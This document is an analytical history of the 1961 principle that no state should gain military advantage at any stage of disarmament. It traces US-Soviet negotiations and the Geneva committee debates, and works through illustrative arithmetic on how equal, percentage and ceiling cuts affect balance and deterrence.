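# The principle that no state gains military advantage at any stage of disarmament

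## The 1961 principle and the negotiations it was written for

On 20 September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union sent the United Nations General Assembly a list of eight principles for future disarmament talks. Under the fifth, no state or group of states may gain a military advantage at any stage of disarmament. The list carries the names of its negotiators, John McCloy for President Kennedy and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet government. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, signed the covering letter with Zorin.

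The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961) sets general and complete disarmament as the goal of all eight of its principles. Every state would disband its armed forces, dismantle its bases, close its military training schools and stop its military spending. It would destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. It would keep only the non-nuclear arms it needed for internal order and would supply men for a United Nations peace force.

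Such a programme takes years, and during that time each government and its rivals still hold part of their old forces. Principle 5 addresses the danger that a government could fall behind its rivals partway through and not survive to the end of the process.

### The argument over what goes first

States have disagreed about the order of disarmament steps since the start of nuclear diplomacy. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to destroy them and put atomic energy under United Nations control. Under this offer, called the Baruch Plan after the American delegate Bernard Baruch, Washington would have given up its bombs only once a control system was working. Moscow wanted the Americans to destroy them first. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, but if the United States had disarmed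 first, it would have had no assurance that nobody else was building one. *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records that Stevenson still spoke of the "tragic consequences" of the Soviet refusal fifteen years later.

The word "balanced" came into the negotiations in the early 1950s. When the General Assembly created its Disarmament Commission in January 1952, it asked for proposals for the "balanced reduction" of all armed forces and armaments. By then the negotiations also covered conventional forces, meaning troops and weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. The Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces, and for years it had demanded an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, whether or not armies were reduced. For the West, such a ban would have removed the one thing that offset the Soviet army.

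Britain and France proposed a way round this on 11 June 1954, in a memorandum that tied nuclear and conventional cuts together in phases. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American disarmament agency, dates the Soviet shift to 30 September of that year, when Moscow agreed to negotiate on the basis of the memorandum. Moscow wavered over the winter, and in the spring of 1955 the two sides still disagreed about force levels, the control organ, inspectors' access and the move from one stage to the next. On nuclear weapons, however, they now disagreed only about timing. Both wanted to cut conventional forces in two stages. The Western plan completed the abolition of nuclear weapons at the end of the second stage, and the Soviet plan completed it at the beginning, after half of the conventional cuts. On 19 April Britain and France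 offered a compromise, a nuclear ban after 75 per cent of the conventional cuts. In May the Soviet Union accepted the Western position on timing. In September Harold Stassen, for the United States, placed a "reservation" on every position his government had taken before that summer, and the chance of agreement was lost.

Soviet plans of 1959 and 1960 had the same goal, but they put the steps in a different order, which changed who would be weak along the way. In September 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev proposed general and complete disarmament in three stages over four years, with armies disbanded in the second stage and nuclear weapons destroyed in the third. The revised plan of June 1960 began instead with delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons to their targets, and moved the closing of foreign bases into the first stage. France had suggested starting with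 delivery vehicles, but Clemens and Griffiths judge the resulting plan "absolutely unacceptable" to the United States and Britain, because they would have lost their main means of deterrence at the outset. The Soviet bloc delegations walked out of the talks on 27 June 1960.

The closest forerunner of Principle 5 is a statement by the Commonwealth prime ministers, who met in London in March 1961. The statement, printed in full in Hansard (1961), calls for eliminating nuclear and conventional weapons in an order that would give no country or group of countries "a significant military advantage" at any stage. In his *Statement by the Prime Minister*, held in the PM Transcripts archive, Australia's Prime Minister took this to mean that both kinds of weapon must be reduced at the same time. Principle 5, which followed six months later, has nearly the same wording but omits "significant".

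### Three rounds of talks

McCloy, a lawyer and banker who had governed the American zone of occupied Germany, was Kennedy's special adviser on disarmament in 1961. Zorin had represented the Soviet Union in the failed talks of 1957 and 1960. They met in Washington from 19 to 30 June, in Moscow from 17 to 29 July and in New York from 6 to 19 September. Their task was to agree on a framework and on the members of a larger conference, rather than to write a treaty.

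The State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions* records McCloy's first draft from the opening day. Disarmament was to proceed through stages of "balanced, phased and safeguarded measures" and at no time "adversely affect the security of any State". The American side began with only this rule about security, and the rule about military advantage was added during the summer.

The Washington talks produced no agreed text. One obstacle was the Soviet wish for a single treaty covering the whole programme, which McCloy treated as a fundamental issue in the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions*. The Moscow talks were more difficult because of Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would put Western access to the city in doubt, and Kennedy had just asked for more money for arms. On 27 July Khrushchev asked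 McCloy how anyone could discuss disarmament with a country that was arming, but he still discussed it at length and gave McCloy a new Soviet draft of the principles. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American embassy thought that the draft "substantially improves" the Soviet position and weakened the American complaint that Moscow would not talk about principles. McCloy asked for a recess.

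By the time McCloy and Zorin met again in New York, East Germany had built the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests. On 14 September the Americans presented a full draft, apparently identical to the final text apart from one sentence about inspecting the weapons that states would still hold. Its preamble followed Soviet wording closely, as McCloy pointed out in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961). Zorin accepted everything except the sentence on inspection.

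McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, advised Kennedy to drop the sentence and take the agreement, mostly for the sake of appearances. They argued that a refusal after such a large Soviet concession would look like a pretext, and that an agreement would end the Soviet "monopoly" on general and complete disarmament as a slogan. They wanted officials to tell the press that the statement was "a fairly limited step" that removed an obstacle to negotiations but did not mean disarmament was imminent. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that he could accept the statement, but that it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan".

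Rusk's description fits Principle 5 particularly well, because the principle contains no numbers, gives no measure of military strength and names no one to judge compliance. Two governments close to a confrontation over Berlin could sign it because it left these matters for later.

The General Assembly nonetheless welcomed the joint statement, recommended that negotiations rest on the agreed principles, and endorsed a new committee of eighteen nations to conduct them. Its First Committee approved the joint American and Soviet draft resolution by acclamation on 13 December, according to the record of the United Nations' *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961). The United Nations table of that session's resolutions shows that the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 20 December, as resolution 1722 (XVI). The new committee met in Geneva in March 1962, and each side brought its own plan for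 a treaty.

### Two tests in one sentence

Under Principle 5, all disarmament measures should be balanced so that at no stage "could any State or group of States gain military advantage" and so that "security is ensured equally for all".

A "balanced" schedule can include a measure that hurts one side more if another measure in the same stage makes up for it. The text does not give a way to tell whether one measure makes up for another.

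The phrase "at no stage" in Principle 5 rules out a plan that ends in equality but gives one side an advantage along the way. Principle 5 depends on Principle 4, which provides for an agreed sequence of stages, with a time limit for each stage and each measure. The parties move to the next stage only after a review and a decision that everyone has carried out the previous measures, that inspectors have verified them, and that any further inspection arrangements are ready. Without that decision, one party might finish its cuts while another was still holding back, even under a balanced schedule. Principle 6 requires strict international control from beginning to end, which provides the information needed to make the decision. The extent of control at each stage depends on the measures in that stage.

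The phrase "State or group of States" brings in alliances, so whether force ceilings are balanced depends on which states are counted as allies. The Western proposals of 1955, for example, would have limited the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. At the upper limit, the United States and the Soviet Union would have been equal. Counting Britain and France with the United States gives the West 2.8 million men against the Soviet Union's 1.5 million. Counting China with the Soviet Union as well gives the East 3 million.

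Principle 5 also omits the word "significant", which the Commonwealth text included. The Commonwealth text allowed a small shift in one side's favour, but Principle 5, read literally, forbids any gain. Since no two countries have the same forces, hardly any cut could leave their relative strength exactly the same. Anyone applying the principle therefore needs a margin of tolerance that the principle itself does not provide.

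The second demand can conflict with the first. Suppose country A has 1,000 nuclear missiles and country B has 200. A surprise attack always destroys three quarters of the victim's missiles, and a country needs 40 surviving missiles to deter an attacker. A state's second-strike force is the weapons it could still use after an attack. A's would be 250 missiles and B's would be 50, so each can deter the other.

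If each side now gives up half its missiles, A has 500 and B has 100. The ratio is still five to one, so by that measure neither side has gained an advantage. But B's second-strike force has dropped to 25, below the 40 it needs to be secure.

Suppose instead that A comes down to 200 missiles and B keeps all of its own. Each would have 50 left after an attack, so their security is equal. But B has risen from a fifth of A's strength to parity, and A's generals could easily call that a gain for B. One can reply that A has lost nothing it needed. That reply puts security ahead of relative strength, and the text of Principle 5 gives neither priority.

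### The forces of 1961

The real forces were harder to compare than A's and B's because the Soviet Union had the advantage in conventional forces in Europe, while the United States led in long-range nuclear weapons. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American Deputy Secretary of Defense, said publicly that the United States had 600 heavy bombers able to reach the Soviet Union and many more medium bombers. He said its second-strike force was at least as large as anything the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He was speaking to reassure allies and warn Moscow, but he was right that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. Many of the medium bombers depended on bases abroad.

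Soviet officials claimed the opposite. In the First Committee on 15 November, less than a month after Gilpatric's speech, Zorin said everyone knew that his country was ahead in means of delivering nuclear weapons. Clemens and Griffiths, writing in 1965, also credit the Soviet Union with a lead in ballistic missiles in 1960. Outsiders had little to check such claims against. In the talks of that year, Moscow had refused to let anyone verify the force figures from which it offered to cut.

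Secrecy was itself a Soviet military asset, and Khrushchev came close to saying so in his July meeting with McCloy. He argued that if inspectors came before disarmament, they would only be gathering intelligence, and what they saw might tempt the other side to abandon disarmament. He refused all access to Soviet missiles and launch pads while the United States kept bases on foreign soil, according to the Soviet record in the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). Early inspection would have made the Soviet Union give up some of its secrecy before any weapons were eliminated, while the United States would have lost much less because far more about its forces was already public.

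Zorin used the new principle against the Americans in that same November debate, eight weeks after he had agreed to it. The first stage of the American programme would reduce each country's armed forces to 2.1 million and restrict delivery vehicles. It did not mention foreign bases, and Zorin said the Soviet Union had none. He recalled that when Washington first proposed the figure of 2.1 million, in 1957, it had openly said that the cut would not interfere with its deployments overseas. He argued that the Soviet Union would therefore lose strength in its main means of defence while the American bases stayed as they were, which conflicted with the rule that no stage may give either side a military advantage. Stevenson, speaking after him, defended the American plan as the boldest and most comprehensive that anyone had put forward, but did not say how bases should be weighed against missiles.

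## Deciding what counts as a military advantage

In the spring of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each brought a three-stage plan that included Principle 5 to the new disarmament committee in Geneva. Article 1 of the Soviet draft treaty of 15 March, which appears in the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977), repeats the principle almost word for word, as does the American outline of 18 April. Stevenson (1962), in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, sent the full text to the General Assembly that November.

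The two governments agreed on this rule, but their plans for the first stage had little in common:

| First-stage measure | Soviet draft treaty | American outline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear delivery vehicles | Complete elimination | 30 per cent cut in each category and type |
| Foreign bases | Closure of all | No cut until the second stage |
| Conventional weapons | Partial cut | 30 per cent cut in each listed category and type |
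| Troops | Partial cut, with large forces remaining | Cut to 2.1 million each for the two powers |
| Nuclear warheads | No cut until a later stage | No cut yet, but an end to making nuclear material for weapons |

Under the Soviet plan, both countries would destroy every missile and aircraft meant to carry nuclear weapons before the first stage ended. They would keep the warheads for the time being, but would have no means of delivering them. The United States would also close its bases abroad. Both countries would reduce their troops and conventional weapons more gradually.

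The American plan called for smaller cuts in nearly everything at once. It sorted weapons into ten categories, from heavy bombers and long-range missiles to tanks, artillery and warships. Each country would declare the types it held in each category, then give up 30 per cent of every type in three yearly steps. Because the cut applied to each type, a government could not fill its quota by scrapping old bombers and keeping all its new missiles. In each step, it would place the weapons in depots under international supervision, then destroy them or convert them to peaceful use.

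If the 600 heavy bombers that Gilpatric had claimed for the United States in 1961 were all of one type, the United States would give up 60 a year and have 420 left after three years. The second stage, also of three years, would halve that to 210, and the third would remove the rest. A country could still produce a limited number of weapons during the first stage if it destroyed an extra one for each one it built. The outline also counted the destructive capability of the larger aircraft and missiles, so that a few powerful new weapons could not replace many weaker ones.

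Under the outline, the United States and the Soviet Union would each reduce their troops to a common ceiling of 2.1 million, however many they had at the start. Weapons would instead face an equal-percentage cut, in which every party gives up the same share of what it holds. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) puts the first reductions in bases in the second stage and makes no distinction between bases at home and abroad, so the complaint that Zorin had made in November 1961 still applied.

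### The case against each plan

Western governments objected that the first stage of the Soviet plan would eliminate the missiles and bombers and remove the American bases in Europe, but leave a smaller Soviet army nearby. In the United Nations debate of late 1962, a defender of the American plan said that this would give the Soviet Union a "tremendous military advantage" at the end of the first stage. The speaker also denied that the American bases in Greece and Turkey were a threat that had to be removed first, saying that those countries had asked for American aid after Khrushchev boasted that he could use rockets against them.

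In late 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had made a similar argument against a much milder American proposal. A panel under William Foster, the head of the new American disarmament agency, had suggested that both powers reduce their long-range delivery vehicles to the same number early on. The Joint Chiefs replied that this would give up American nuclear superiority for almost nothing in return. They argued that equal nuclear forces could upset "the uneasy balance of opposing military power" while the Soviet Union kept its conventional superiority. By that reasoning, a first stage that left no delivery vehicles at all would be worse.

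In March 1964, Lukanov of Bulgaria defended the Soviet plan against Western delegates who had called its first stage overloaded and close to total disarmament. He replied, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1964), that states would still have very large armed forces and a large share of their conventional weapons. This answers the charge of total disarmament but not that of military advantage, because the remaining forces would be the ones in which the Soviet Union was stronger.

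The Eastern case against the American plan was that it left the American nuclear lead in place. A speaker for the Soviet side told the United Nations in the same debate that the United States had several thousand nuclear delivery vehicles, so a 30 per cent cut would scarcely affect its capacity to launch a surprise attack. The lead was also growing. Lukanov recalled that Foster, by then the chief American delegate in Geneva, had said that in 1965 the United States would have 750 per cent more of its most terrible weapons than when the committee began its work in 1962. Taken literally, that is eight and a half times as many, and a 30 per cent cut would still leave about six times the 1962 number. Lukanov concluded that when Western delegates talked of balance, they meant nuclear supremacy.

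The percentages favoured both sides, because for the first three years each would keep its lead in the weapons where it was ahead. A country with more tanks than its rival, for example, would still have more after both had given up 30 per cent. An American could call this fair, but a Soviet planner had little reason to agree if he thought that nuclear weapons, where the Americans led, were the only ones that could destroy his country.

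### The nuclear umbrella

In September 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, changed his government's plan by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a limited, agreed number of nuclear missiles until the end of the second stage. They would still eliminate all their other delivery vehicles in the first stage. Delegates called the retained missiles a "nuclear umbrella", or a minimum deterrent. Scientists from East and West had discussed the idea since 1960 at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings on nuclear dangers.

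Gromyko's change met part of the Western objection. If a government broke the agreement during the first two stages, or had hidden some missiles, the other side could still retaliate. But the umbrella would have ended before the third stage, when states would still have some conventional forces. On 19 September 1963 the Soviet Union extended it to the end of the third stage, when, under either plan, states would have only the forces they needed for internal order.

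Several governments outside the two alliances liked the new version. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Second Meeting* (1964) quotes Sweden's delegate, who told the General Assembly in October 1963 that the umbrella gave the main parties military security and so created political confidence. The delegate argued that the great powers would risk much less by committing themselves to disarm if they kept some missiles. In March 1964 India suggested that the committee adopt the principle of a minimum deterrent as the basis for its further work. Even the British delegate spoke that June of an advance in the Soviet position, as another member reminded the committee three weeks later.

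The United States was less enthusiastic about the umbrella. On 1 September 1964 its delegate, Timberlake, denied that it was a compromise and said it showed only a growth in Soviet realism. Klusak of Czechoslovakia answered him a week later, complaining in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1964) that the Americans had not made "even the slightest change" to their own proposals on delivery vehicles since April 1962.

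Klusak also reviewed the objections of Western delegates, who said that the plan was vague, that it would upset the military balance, and that peacekeeping machinery had to exist before states gave up so much. Britain had argued on 25 August that it was unreasonable to expect states to destroy most of their main means of security so quickly without much more confidence between them. Klusak thought these objections were excuses for a deeper attachment to nuclear weapons.

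The West had a better reason to doubt the Soviet proposal. An umbrella of a few missiles might deter a nuclear attack on the United States but do little to deter an army from crossing into West Germany, and NATO relied on the larger American nuclear force to do both. The Joint Chiefs had written in 1961 that at every stage of disarmament the United States needed a secure nuclear force for retaliation, forces able to fight something short of general war, and enough to back up allies.

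### The working group that never met

Under the Soviet proposal, each side would keep an agreed number of missiles, with the figure left for negotiation. In June 1964 Zorin, who was back in Geneva for the Soviet Union, proposed a working group to settle the technical details, on the condition that the committee first accept the umbrella in principle.

Foster agreed to a working group but not to the condition. On 16 June he proposed that the group deal with delivery vehicles under the existing agenda and be free to discuss any relevant proposal, including the American one. Western delegates were even willing to let the group discuss the umbrella first, but they would not accept in advance that all other delivery vehicles must be eliminated in the first stage.

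Zorin argued on 23 June that a group with no common principle would achieve nothing, and he supported this with examples from earlier diplomacy. The San Francisco conference of 1945 had drafted the United Nations Charter quickly because an earlier conference had settled the main principles. In 1963, once three governments had agreed on what to ban, they took less than two weeks to write the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the well-qualified experts who met in 1958 to discuss surprise attack had achieved nothing, because one side wanted to talk about disarmament and the other about inspection.

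Nigeria's delegate, Obi, proposed a compromise on the same day. He pointed out that the Western plan also implied a small remaining nuclear force at some point, probably in the third stage, so the two sides differed over when to reach it. He suggested that they accept an umbrella "at the earliest possible point" and promise to eliminate all other delivery vehicles as early as possible. This did not settle the timing, which was the matter in dispute. By September Klusak was telling the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that a group on Western terms would be "a stillborn child".

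Zorin's examples do not quite fit this case. Governments can agree to ban tests in the atmosphere before they have worked out the wording of the ban, but the number of missiles in the umbrella was part of the principle itself. Fifty missiles each might leave a country unable to retaliate after a surprise attack, while 500 might leave it safe. Until someone named a figure and said how well the missiles would be protected, neither the Western governments nor the Soviet government could tell whether the plan met Principle 5. The Western position also had a weakness, because a group free to discuss every plan could have talked for years without choosing one.

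### What the delegates thought the rule required

Klusak gave the plainest statement of the Eastern view of Principle 5 in his speech of 8 September 1964. He called it "utterly groundless" to claim that any paragraph of the 1961 Joint Statement requires states to maintain the existing military balance. He argued that disarmament had to change that balance. Huge stockpiles gave no state any security, he said, so the sooner and more radically the situation changed, the better.

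In March, Lukanov had argued more closely from the text of the Joint Statement. He asked where it required the same reductions at every stage, or the same treatment for every type of weapon. He found nothing in it to stop states from abolishing one type completely in one stage and cutting other types by a percentage in another. He also said that the American plan did not follow strict equality throughout, and that it left so much for the third stage that this stage was the overloaded one.

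Both men were right about the wording. The Joint Statement does not mention an existing balance, and Principle 5 does not prescribe equal cuts. But Principle 5 forbids a state to "gain" military advantage, and a gain is a change from an earlier position. The forces that states have when the treaty begins are the obvious starting point. Someone who rejects that starting point, as Klusak did, has to name another or explain how to recognise a gain without one.

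The Eastern delegates had a stronger argument about percentages. Zorin made it on 16 June 1964, at the meeting covered by the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the 190th Meeting* (1964). Klusak later summarized it, saying that a percentage reduction does not guarantee equal security in all circumstances and may give one side an advantage at the other's expense. He said that no Western delegation had answered Zorin's analysis in the twelve weeks since. India, which belonged to neither alliance, made the same point on 1 September. The example of countries A and B, in which an equal cut left B without its deterrent, supports this argument.

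Nigeria gave more weight to the existing balance than India did. In June Obi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that no agreement should cause "a radical disruption of the balance which appears to exist". He applied this to both conventional and nuclear weapons. If disarmament tempted a power to try even a conventional attack, he said, the result could be a nuclear war, however far the removal of nuclear weapons had gone. He had no objection to the substance of Gromyko's plan, or even to a more drastic one, so long as it did not dangerously upset the balance of power. By ruling out only a "radical" disruption, he restored the tolerance for small shifts that the Commonwealth prime ministers had allowed in 1961 and Principle 5 had left out.

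In their 1961 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs denied that the United States had accepted parity, meaning equal numbers, when Kennedy presented his disarmament programme that September. Some officials thought it had, but the Chiefs wrote that the programme rested on "balance", which included geographic, economic, political and ideological factors as well as numbers. For example, an American division had to cross an ocean to reach Germany, while a Soviet one did not. If such factors counted, a fair result would probably not be an equal number of missiles.

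They also thought that equal numbers could make war more likely. With fewer delivery vehicles, the United States might be unable to strike back effectively after an attack, which would give the Soviet Union more reason to attack first. A limit on numbers might also push both sides into a race to build faster and more effective weapons.

This memorandum partly supports Lukanov's suspicion. The Joint Chiefs said they wanted the United States to keep a nuclear advantage, but only until the Soviet bloc had significantly reduced its conventional forces, Soviet nuclear strength had also come down, and an adequate international body could enforce the peace. They saw the nuclear lead as a counterweight to the Soviet army. Still, their version of the rule was meant to ensure that no nation would gain an advantage over the United States, whereas Principle 5 protects every state.

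The Joint Chiefs' idea of balance is also hard to write into a treaty. They doubted that anyone could set a figure in advance, whether 1,000 delivery vehicles, 500, or any other, because the right level would depend on the threat and the politics of the day. That may be a reasonable view for a general, but a government deciding whether to sign a schedule needs to know what it will have left at the end of each stage.

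### Three readings of the rule

The argument in Geneva contains three different ideas of military advantage. A state may gain an advantage by becoming stronger relative to its rival than it was before, by having larger forces than its rival, or by becoming able to attack a rival that can no longer deter it or defend itself. Each idea leads to a different rule for cutting forces.

Suppose that A still has 1,000 missiles and B has 200, but A's army has 1 million soldiers and B's has 2 million. As before, a surprise attack destroys three quarters of the victim's missiles, and a country needs 40 surviving missiles to deter an attacker.

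One rule is to keep the present ratio. At every stage A must have five times as many missiles as B, and B must have twice as many soldiers as A. This permits equal-percentage cuts of any size and forbids almost everything else, including a common ceiling. The rule is attractive because everyone can check it from a list of weapons, without any theory of how a war would go. But it preserves every existing lead until the last weapon is gone, and it doesn't protect a country whose force becomes too small to survive an attack. The weapons cuts in the American outline follow this rule, but the troop cuts do so only if the two armies were the same size at the start. The Joint Chiefs wanted something looser, a balance of overall strength in which one kind of force could make up for another.

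Another rule is to move both sides to equal levels, so A cuts to 200 missiles and B cuts its army to 1 million. The rule lets the side that holds more make the larger cut, but it forbids a schedule that leaves either side permanently ahead. The ratio rule counts each lost lead as a gain for the other side, so supporters of equal levels have to reply that ending one side's old advantage does not give the other a new one.

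The order of the cuts matters because if A gives up its 800 extra missiles first, it loses its lead while B's army is still twice the size of A's, which is what the Joint Chiefs feared. The two could instead move together in four steps, with A giving up 200 missiles and B discharging 250,000 soldiers at each step. Neither would then have to give up its whole lead before the other began. This works only if both accept 200 missiles as a fair exchange for 250,000 soldiers.

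Gromyko's original first stage would have left both sides equal in delivery vehicles, since neither would have had any. The West objected that the other imbalances would remain. A nuclear umbrella with the same number of missiles on each side would also be equal in this sense.

The remaining rule is to keep each side able to deter or defend. If a quarter of a country's missiles would survive an attack and it needs 40 survivors, it must keep at least 160. A may therefore give up 840 missiles and B only 40. The rule allows unequal cuts and a continuing lead, provided that neither country falls below the minimum. It forbids a cut that takes B to 100 missiles, even if A makes a larger cut. If B hides its missiles better, so that half would survive an attack, it needs only 80.

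This rule was the basis for the umbrella and for Sweden's support of it. The Joint Chiefs also applied the rule when they insisted on a secure force for retaliation. They wanted more than the protection against nuclear attack that Gromyko offered, because they also wanted to protect allies from a larger army. In the example, A might agree that 160 missiles would deter B from a missile attack and still refuse to give up the other 840 until B's army was smaller.

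In Principle 5, the ban on gaining advantage fits the ratio rule best, and the promise of equal security fits the rule about deterrence and defence. A drafter can satisfy both rules at first with a 20 per cent cut, which takes A from 1,000 missiles to 800 and B from 200 to 160. The ratio is unchanged and both states are safe. B then has to stop, and A has to continue alone until it also reaches 160. Once A is cutting alone, the treaty must state explicitly that A's loss of surplus missiles does not count as an advantage for B, or A will say that the schedule has broken the ban on gaining advantage.

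Neither country can go below 160 missiles without losing its deterrent, yet general and complete disarmament requires both to go to zero. By then, something else must protect them. The West demanded peacekeeping machinery for this purpose, which Klusak called a possible pretext for delay. The Soviet plan relied on measures under the United Nations Charter and on the safety that disarmament itself would bring.

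## Choosing the size of the cuts

After deciding what counts as a military advantage, a drafter has to decide how much each side gives up. The simplest schedules cut both sides by the same number of weapons, cut both by the same percentage, or bring both down to a common ceiling. If the sides start out unequal, each rule changes something that one side can call an advantage for the other. The numbers below for countries A and B are illustrative, and figures for real forces come from the sources named with them.

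### Equal amounts

Suppose state A has 1,000 tanks and state B has 700, and each scraps 300. A now has 700 and B has 400. A had 1.43 times as many tanks as B before the cut and has 1.75 times as many after it, because 300 tanks were 30 per cent of A's force and 43 per cent of B's. If each then scrapped another 400, A would have 300 tanks and B would have none.

Fighting strength may change by more than the number of weapons does. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a simple model of battle in which every weapon can fire at the enemy and destroys targets at a steady rate. A larger force benefits twice in this model, because it fires more shots and loses a smaller share of its weapons to each enemy hit.

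Watkins derives the result by treating two forces as equally strong when they lose the same proportion of their weapons in the same time. Suppose A has *m* weapons that each destroy *a* enemy weapons an hour, and B has *n* weapons that each destroy *b*. Each hour, A loses *bn* weapons, or *bn/m* of its force, and B loses *am/n* of its force. These proportions are equal when *am*² = *bn*². A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons, which is Lanchester's square law.

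If the tanks are equally good, A is about 2.0 times as strong as B before the cut and about 3.1 times as strong after it. In a fight to the finish, A would lose 286 tanks before the cut but 126 after it, so the treaty would more than halve A's losses in defeating B.

Real battles do not follow the law closely. The Dupuy Institute (2016) reports that repeated tests, including several by Thomas Lucas of the Naval Postgraduate School, indicate that the equations do not really work for ground combat. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay call the model insightful but "overly simple". Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, find it useful for teaching the power of concentration but largely irrelevant to the American military's simulations, which also account for terrain, preparation and tactics. The figure of 3.1 is therefore not a forecast, but A's lead would still grow, from 1.43 to 1.75,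 even if strength rose only in proportion to numbers.

An equal cut barely changes the ratio between two forces if it is small compared with both. In 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. The Eastern side proposed that each alliance first withdraw 20,000 men. *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* (Baroch, 1977) cites a State Department estimate of 925,000 Eastern ground troops and 777,000 Western ones. On those figures, the first step would have raised the ratio of Eastern to Western troops only from 1.190 to 1.196.

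### Equal percentages

After that first step, the Eastern plan called for every participating state to cut its forces by 5 per cent and then by another 10 per cent. NATO objected because equal-percentage cuts do not change the ratio between the two sides' forces. As Baroch records, a NATO spokesman said in December 1976 that the plan would write the East's superiority in soldiers and tanks into a treaty.

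Equal percentage cuts in nuclear missiles can also deprive the weaker side of its deterrent, as in the earlier example of A's 1,000 missiles and B's 200. That example fixed the damage from a surprise attack at three quarters. Suppose instead that each attacking missile destroys its target half the time, so that the damage depends on how many the attacker can fire. A can aim five missiles at each of B's. The chance that a target survives all five is one half to the fifth power, or 1 in 32, so about 6 of B's 200 missiles survive.

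After a 30 per cent cut on both sides, A has 700 missiles and B has 140. A can still aim five at each target, and about 4 of B's missiles survive. After a 90 per cent cut, A has 100 and B has 20. An average of 0.6 now survive, and B has a slightly worse than even chance of keeping any. The share of B's missiles that survives is the same after both cuts because the ratio stays at five to one, but B's second-strike force depends on the number that survive, which has fallen almost to zero.

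A does not face the same danger. Before the 90 per cent cut, B could destroy about 100 of A's 1,000 missiles by attacking first. After the cut, it could destroy about 10 of A's 100, and A would have 90 left to retaliate.

The example is unfavourable to B because it assumes that A fires all its missiles, which few governments would risk. If A holds back half of them, about 38 of B's missiles survive an attack made before any cuts. A 90 per cent cut still reduces the number of survivors to about 4.

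### Common ceilings

A common ceiling of 700 tanks would require A to scrap 300 and B to scrap none. That breaks the rule of keeping the present ratio but satisfies the rule of equal levels.

With missiles, a common ceiling also improves the weaker side's security much more than the other rules do. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same starting forces, again assuming that the attacker fires all its missiles.

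| Schedule | A's missiles | B's missiles | B's survivors if A attacks | A's survivors if B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 900 |
| Each gives up 100 | 900 | 100 | 0.2 | 850 |
| Each gives up 30 per cent | 700 | 140 | 4 | 630 |
| Each gives up 90 per cent | 100 | 20 | 0.6 | 90 |
| Common ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Under the ceiling, each side has only enough missiles to aim one at each of the other side's missiles, and half would survive an attack. A has given up 800 missiles and its lead, but it could still retaliate with 100.

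In Vienna in November 1973, NATO proposed a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. By the State Department's figures, the West would have had to remove 77,000 men and the East 225,000. In 1977 the Czechoslovak delegate, Meisner, complained that the socialist states would have to cut three times as much as the West, which was about right. The dispute was over whether the East was entitled to keep its numerical lead.

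By the late 1980s the Soviet government had changed its mind. In November 1987 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to the Federation of American Scientists that imbalances should be removed by reducing the arms of whichever side was ahead. This could require one side to cut far more than the other. A West German draft of 1988 set ceilings 5 per cent below NATO's level in the main ground weapons. By NATO's estimates, the East would have had to remove 25,000 tanks and the West 800, according to the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies' *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe*.

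Even Soviet officials who accepted unequal cuts wanted the West to give up something real in return. Jonathan Dean, a former American negotiator in Vienna, proposed ceilings that would have required this. The first would be 10 per cent below the level of whichever side had fewer weapons. The ceilings would then fall by another 10 per cent every two years, reaching a 50 per cent reduction after ten years. In the tank example, the first ceiling would be 630, so A would scrap 370 tanks and B would scrap 70.

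### Holding a front

Equal forces can become less secure as they shrink, because the frontier they defend stays the same length. In the 1980s many Western planners thought that a defender needed about one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres of front, however small the attacking army was. On a front of 850 kilometres, that meant 28 to 34 divisions. Conetta and Knight (1990), in *How Low Can NATO Go*, explain why this need does not fall in proportion to the other side's cuts. A smaller attacking army can strike in fewer places at once, but the defender does not know which places, so it must prepare to defend the whole front.

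Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, doubted that there was a fixed minimum. They built a computer model in which an attacker masses its forces at one point, while the defender spreads out along the whole frontier and then rushes reserves to the point of attack. Terrain limits how many attackers fit into the first assault, so the attacker can still fill that space after cuts, but the defender is thinner everywhere. Equal cuts therefore improve the attacker's odds at that point.

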